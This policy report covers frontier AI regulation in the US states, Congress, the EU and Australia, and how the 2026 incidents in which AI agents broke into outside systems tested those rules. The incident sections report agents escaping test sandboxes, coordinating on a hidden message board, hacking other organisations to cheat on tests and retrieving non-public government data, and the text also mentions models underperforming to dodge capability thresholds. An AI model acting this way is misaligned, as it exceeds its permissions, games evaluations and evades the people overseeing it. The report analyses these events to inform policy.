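The two groups therefore agree on much of what legislators should do first. They differ more on what to do about a severe risk when the evidence is thin. Bommasani and colleagues treat thin evidence mainly as a reason to study the risk before restricting anything. Casper and colleagues think the evidence may be thin because no rule made companies produce it.

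The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma, between acting too early and waiting too long. Xavier concludes that governments should act on the best evidence they have, state how uncertain it is, and revise the rules as they learn. He adds that speculation alone can't justify broad restrictions. He also cites OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, which range from a plateau to faster progress. The OECD thinks the evidence can't rule out any of them. A duty to report incidents makes sense in all of these scenarios.

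The worked example of the threshold for early rules assumed a 50% chance of passing the wrong rule and a loss of 40 from being stuck with it. If a year of incident reports reduced that chance to 30%, the average loss would fall by 0.2 × 40 = 8, even if the reports prevented no harm themselves. A reporting duty would then be worth passing if its burden were less than 8. But the reports can provide this benefit only if smaller incidents come before the disaster and companies notice them.

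Even some people who think it is too early for comprehensive rules support transparency. In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that nobody yet knows whether to regulate models, the systems built on them or the companies. He points out that the EU added general-purpose models to its AI Act, then had to adjust again when developers found ways to improve models after training. For now, he favours whistleblower protection and reporting duties, partly because these would show legislators what kind of technology they are dealing with. He also warns that it is bad politics to call AI the most dangerous invention in history and then ask only for small measures.

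### Why compute thresholds age

Legislators use training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. An outsider can also roughly check the figure from the number of chips and how long they ran. But a fixed computation threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of danger each year.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

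The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a striking example within four months of the veto. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about one-thirtieth of the computing power set as SB 1047's threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1 makes Newsom's warning about smaller models more plausible, although nobody has shown that R1 could cause a catastrophe.

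Developers can also use more computation when a model answers, for example by letting it reason for an hour instead of a minute, or by having it write a hundred solutions and keeping the one that passes a test. None of this computation counts as training. Leicht thinks SB 1047's threshold would already have been an unreliable way to identify the most capable models by mid-2025.

A third way to stay under the compute threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The small model picks up some of the large model's skills with much less computation. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold. The small model usually won't match the large one in every field, but it may come close in the one that matters to an attacker.

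A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as companies spend more on training. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then, many models above the threshold may be ordinary products, and some of the more dangerous ones may be below it.

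### Attempts to repair the threshold

Illinois counts the computation used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards the total, as well as the original training run. This accounts for much of the improvement that comes after the original run, but leaves out computation at the time of use.

California, New York and Illinois also apply their heaviest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test exempts universities and small firms even if training at this scale becomes cheap. But it could also exempt a well-funded company that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product. In Illinois, such a company would still have to report serious incidents if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it wouldn't need a safety framework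 or an audit.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of individual models. A company might qualify based on its total spending on AI research, and its duties would then cover security, internal use and decision-making. Such a law wouldn't need rewriting each time developers change their training methods, but it would be less useful against a small company that copies a dangerous capability cheaply.

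Since the veto, lawmakers have moved away from letting an agency update the number, though that seems the easiest fix. Under SB 53, California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Illinois's agency must recommend updates in its annual reports, the first of which is due by January 2029, 30 months after the governor signed the law. Even if AI time horizons double only every seven months, they will grow about 20-fold in those 30 months.

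A law could also take effect only when models pass a capability test, as in the companies' own if-then commitments. Leicht thinks this would work badly today. If an expert panel decides when the condition is met, nobody can plan for it, and if the condition is a specific test result, a developer could make its model underperform to stay outside the law. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that has no immediate effect.

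### What the states passed

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, kept the publication and reporting duties but dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the annual audit and the shutdown requirement. This time Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and several other business groups were against it unless the legislature amended it.

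New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and California then turned to the people who would check developers' claims.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Highest penalty | Proposed | Signed | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
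| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Similar, with reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | May 2026 (AI text) | July 2026 | January 2027, framework and audit January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state credential | Prove expertise, report yearly | Loss of the credential | February 2025 | September 2026 | Entry rules due May 2027 |
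| California AB 1405 | Anyone auditing AI for compliance with state law | Register, stay independent of the client | Removal from the register | February 2025 | September 2026 | January 2029 |

SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*) and took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), a rule delay of just under 12 months. That is much shorter than the EU's 44 months for general-purpose models, but SB 53 benefited from the long argument over SB 1047. The delay was 23 months if counted from the introduction of that earlier bill.

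Illinois was even faster because its legislature reused an existing bill, a common practice in state legislatures. Digital Policy Alert records that SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. In May 2026 the state senate replaced the entire text with AI rules, and both chambers passed it that month. The incident-reporting duty will apply about seven months after the new text appeared, and the audit duty after 19 months.

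Illinois's main addition is the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. California's SB 1047 would have started such audits in January 2026, so its veto delayed the first compulsory audits by two years.

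The audit mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. Each developer decides in its framework which risks to test for and how to respond to them, and Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking that framework. This makes the company's pledges enforceable, but also gives the company a reason to promise less. A company that weakens its framework only has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

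The fines are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU AI Act. Such a fine is unlikely to stop a release worth billions, though publicity and the threat of lawsuits may matter more.

The new laws also define incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Illinois counts the theft of weights or a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The one clear exception to this requirement is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The narrower definitions make the reports less useful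 as evidence, because legislators most need to hear about near misses before a disaster happens.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced that February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could therefore publish a mediocre protocol, follow it carelessly and avoid paying for a disaster, even where ordinary negligence law might have held it liable.

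California's 2026 laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, although Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the public can't expect industry to "grade its own homework". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a company that hires one may have some protection in court, because SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model.

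Nine days after signing these two laws, Newsom ordered the state to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the new deadline for opening the register of auditors. Newsom also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing auditors inside frontier developers, widening incident reports to include loss of control, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. He had rejected a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

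### Money and lobbying

AI companies have put much more money into politics since SB 1047. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects too, spent over $24 million in 2024.

Election spending soon far exceeded what AI developers spent on lobbying. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

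These sums don't show what effect the spending had. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After heavy lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text closer to California's SB 53. The revised law omitted the ban. But Hochul also had a respectable reason to want a law that matched California's, and the industry had failed to stop either state from legislating.

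### Washington tries to stop the states

Companies that fail to block AI laws in the states can still ask Congress for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without adding federal safety rules to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. Leicht thinks the fight was closer than that margin, and senators had been negotiating a five-year version until the night before.

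On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried again with an executive order. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal money for broadband. The order also asked officials to draft a national standard for Congress.

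The order didn't stop the largest states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within ten days of it. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* reports that by the end of September, Newsom had signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills California's legislature sent him that year. Political pressure may have worked better in Republican states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed a Republican member's AI transparency bill, and the bill did not pass.

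### The case for one national rule

A single national rule has advantages. Crowell & Moring points out that the state laws reach any developer whose models people can use in California, New York or Illinois, which includes every major developer in the world. People in the other 47 states therefore live with rules made by legislators they can't vote out. Federal agencies also have the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, and no state could easily build that expertise. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the number of AI bills state lawmakers introduced nearly doubled in 2025. A company selling hiring software, for example, may therefore face a different definition of bias in each state.

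The complaint about a patchwork is much weaker for the laws on frontier developers. All three laws use the same computation and revenue thresholds, and a company can meet the different reporting deadlines by following the shortest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect already created a national standard.

Preemption would cause little delay if Congress passed a federal rule of similar strength at the same time. If Congress displaced the state laws first and debated the replacement later, it would remove a reporting duty that California can already enforce and restart the rule delay. Illinois's SB 315 offers a way to avoid this by letting a developer follow a federal rule instead, as long as that rule is at least as strict on reporting and requires an equivalent independent audit.

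## What the incidents of 2026 showed about the rules in force

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's duty to report serious incidents had applied for six months and the EU's duties on new general-purpose models for eleven. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs and visiting websites. It soon emerged that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal in June, and that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Neither developer had meant its agents to access those systems, so each case was a small loss of control.

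### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. They found ways to leave one another messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for the answers. On 11 and 12 July, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

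Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so much of this cheating could not have raised their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and published a notice on 16 July about an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

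OpenAI could have acted about six weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. When the agents' activity brought down a server in early July, the managers who handled the failure didn't know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the server and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

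OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was looking up spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

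Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody dealt with it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

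Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". The company could have raised the matter more easily when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, a meeting reported in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

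The first official account was also incomplete. Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. TechRadar reports that OpenAI later acknowledged its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration details. Another model had obtained non-public information about a database from a service that maps past fires in New South Wales.

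### Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic found six runs in which models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that four of the six affected the same organisation.

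That is about one run in 23,500. A developer that runs tests on such a scale can still expect several break-ins, so a very low failure rate isn't enough to keep agents contained.

The models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that runs tests for it, had left the practice environment connected to the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the incidents between April and July.

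| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–12 July | 19 June | April to July |
| Developer found out | 20 July | By 12 August | Between 21 and 30 July |
| Developer told the victim | 21 July | 10 September | Unclear |
| Public disclosure | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 24 September | 30 July |

These incidents are good evidence for incident reporting because one disclosure led to the others. OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic checked its own tests for the same problem because of OpenAI's announcement. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet, the two older incidents might still be unknown.

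### What the rules did

No rule prevented any of the three incidents. The EU AI Act came closest to applying in full. Its code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so if that period began when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a report on the Hugging Face incident was due by 25 July. The EU commissioner in charge said in November that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that does not establish whether they met the deadline. The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing.

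California's SB 53 fits these events badly. As in Illinois, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the California State Assembly analysis gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of the three incidents came close to meeting either test. Both states also count some deception by a model, and someone could argue that OpenAI's agents deceived the company when they built a hidden message board, but OpenAI could easily dispute that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

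Even if a developer did report under SB 53, the public might not find out. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the reports are exempt from public-records laws and the state publishes only an anonymized annual summary. Companies may report more frankly in private, but a confidential report can't prompt a rival to check its own tests, the way OpenAI's announcement did, unless the state passes the warning on.

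Another part of SB 53 fits the Hugging Face case better, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are usually due every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, although a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. OpenAI's agents went from reaching the internet to breaking into Hugging Face in under seven weeks, so all of this could happen between two summaries. A summary also covers only the risks that the company thought to assess.

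Ordinary criminal law applied to everyone without a new bill, but it generally punishes people who meant to break in or knew they had no permission. OpenAI's staff had not told the agent to enter the Medicare portal, and a court can't convict an agent. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, but nobody has tested that view in court. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, although the victim was the government itself. Hugging Face did go to law enforcement, but The Record could not establish in July whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

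Privacy law provided little basis for action, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent saw patient records. Such laws also usually require whoever holds the data to report a breach, and Services Australia could not have reported one it had not noticed.

A reporting duty on developers would have helped in the Medicare case, but only partly. If Australia had required notice within five days of discovery, as the EU code does, OpenAI would have had to write by 17 August at the latest, 24 days earlier than it did. But that deadline would not have shortened the first 54 of the 83 days, which passed before its security team is known to have recorded the breach. Legislators would also need to require developers to monitor their agents, and would need to tell companies where to send the warning.

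### What the companies chose to do

The largest changes after the incidents were voluntary. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and in September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models. Anthropic also halted training temporarily, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary.

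OpenAI's new internal rules are unusually specific. Software must now monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious type is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether OpenAI had followed these rules. They are better drafted than much of what legislators have written, but OpenAI can drop them without anyone else's approval.

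By contrast, the law mainly required both companies to report serious incidents to the EU and answer the Commission's questions. The United States had no federal equivalent, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the proposals still before Congress on 4 December.

Australia responded with plans for a law. On 10 November Albanese's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, but kept the full report secret. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

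Ministers promised to go further than the recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. Officials will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in, but a court would have to decide which steps were reasonable. Leaving monitoring software off during a hacking test might be an early example of failing to take such steps.

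The Australian government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Disclosure is currently up to the companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting duty, according to Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

### How serious the harm was

The direct damage was small. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained limited private data and many credentials, and copied some private test data to a public page. They took aggregate statistics and internal file names from the Medicare portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists much worse breaches in Australia that didn't involve rogue agents. In 2022, the health insurer Medibank lost personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people. A later attack on the prescription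 service MediSecure exposed data on about 12.9 million people and forced the company into administration.

The agents also showed some restraint, though it was a poor substitute for security controls. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that some agents refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others had doubts but dropped them when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board.

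Larger harm has become more plausible since then. OpenAI judged in September that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to match the abilities of the July agents soon. In OpenAI's tests, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, but someone who downloads a model can leave those protections out.

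Defenders also have less time to fix flaws. Tony Burke, Australia's cybersecurity minister, said the gap between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. He was making a political case, and an average like that can hide wide variation. Still, in October the government had to take several websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

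Evidence on biological weapons is less alarming so far, although Anthropic has kept safeguards against them because its tests can't rule out the danger. In a randomised trial conducted in summer 2025 and published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. About 5% of the people with access to AI models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and it used models a year older than those involved in the break-ins.

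### Warnings or missed deadlines?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Given the damage, that is fair, and it supports the view that legislators still have time. Nobody died, the victims recovered, and two leading developers interrupted profitable work to fix their security. Albanese likewise called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, but warned that a similar event elsewhere might be more serious.

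Services Australia never noticed the agent in its portal, and Anthropic learned of incidents dating back to April only when it searched in July. OpenAI had its own warning in May and carried on. An incident that does little harm is useful as a warning only if somebody recognises it. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because less conspicuous agents would be harder to find. The rules had already come too late to ensure that victims were told promptly.

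Binding rules could still take effect before a worse incident. If a legislature had introduced a reporting bill on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted its part, and moved as fast as Illinois did, the duty to report would apply in February 2027. At the pace of SB 53 it would apply in July 2027, and at the pace of the EU AI Act, counted from the 2021 proposal, in November 2030. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, they would manage tasks about three times as long by February 2027 and eight times as long by July 2027. California could save some of that time by amending SB 53 to cover a loss of control that injures nobody, since the law already specifies who must report and to whom.

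## The federal government in Washington, June to December 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier AI. By 4 December, 136 days after the admission, Congress had passed neither bill, nor any other safety law for frontier developers. In that time the White House persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary accord, agreed deadlines with them and set up a task force. These months are a good test of how fast Washington can move, because demand for rules was unusually strong, even among the companies that would have to follow them.

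### Developers ask for limits

In July, more than 1,300 employees of major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on AI systems that do a growing share of AI research. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that they wanted governments to support an international effort to manage this trend. Two House members responded in late August with a bill that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed federal AI Safety Institute, track how much AI research AI systems can do on their own. Companies could still refuse CAISI's tests.

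OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers, companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, the only one of these steps it could take alone.

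A company can have selfish reasons for wanting a law and still mean what it says, because the law would also bind its careless rivals. Anthropic cited such rivals when it dropped its promise to pause. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called this a "collective action problem" in October. Schiff (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that Congress should make every AI company accept independent monitors.

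Sceptics became more suspicious of Anthropic's motives on 16 October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and let in outside evaluators. But according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

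Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sees the draft as a sign that business interests won out over safety, and warns that passing it could forestall stronger rules. An Anthropic spokesperson called its policies "sensible". Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft borrows language from California's laws, and like SB 53 it sets harm thresholds far above the damage in any recent incident. A judge could act before the damage happened, but only if someone proved that the threat was both imminent and enormous.

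President Trump opposes slowing AI down. According to AP, he bristles at anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries. His officials do take some of the dangers seriously. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that a remarkable shift in their statements and actions began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. But the administration still prefers voluntary commitments over laws.

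### An accord with dates but no penalties

Trump and six company leaders signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the White House pledges of 2023, are not on the list.

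Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to get into other people's systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an external auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

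In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated. One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report breaches. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

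On 3 December the task force and the companies set dates for parts of the accord. CNA (2026) reports the White House's account of these dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

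A company that misses one of these dates faces no penalty under the accord, which creates no legal duty for an agency to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceiving the public, so it might act against a developer that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but probably not against one that admitted it was late. The White House could still criticise a company that missed a date or put pressure on it in other ways.

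The accord is nevertheless quick. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires any developer to be audited. But the minimum standards, which each company sets for itself, are not due until a month after the auditors are in place.

### What the government can already stop

No statute requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing a model. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks companies for early access to new models, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the resulting reviews as voluntary. In July, officials sent the companies draft standards for new releases, which were also voluntary (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*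 notes that Congress had not formally authorised CAISI.

The government had already used export controls to force Anthropic to halt access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June. The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company passes sensitive technology to foreigners. Officials could apply this existing law without a vote in Congress, but it is a poor substitute for a safety rule because it governs who receives a technology and is not designed to decide whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

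*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. That may be right in practice, since the June stoppage gave developers good reason to get officials' agreement first. But the practice lasts only as long as officials want it to, and no outsider can tell which test a model has to pass. Anthropic's draft bill also seems to rule out another stoppage like the one in June unless a judge agrees, which helps explain why Hashim thinks the bill could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

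### Four bills, from June to December

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious federal proposal on 4 June, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered subjects from school curriculums to cooling data centres, and would give CAISI legal authority and $100 million a year for three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a developer in breach for a month could owe $30 million, far more than under the state laws.

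In return, the draft would have displaced state laws on developing AI models for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that preempting state laws made it harmful on balance. Anton Leicht thought the trade might be worthwhile because Washington would finally start building an agency that understood frontier models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes this dispute, which depended on whether a Congress under Democratic control would soon pass something better. That Congress's bills have been stronger so far, but none has become law.

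The safety part of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. This took seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Progress then slowed. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and Irwin (2026) complained about this in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* as reports of further incidents came out. Obernolte told an audience that month it was "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

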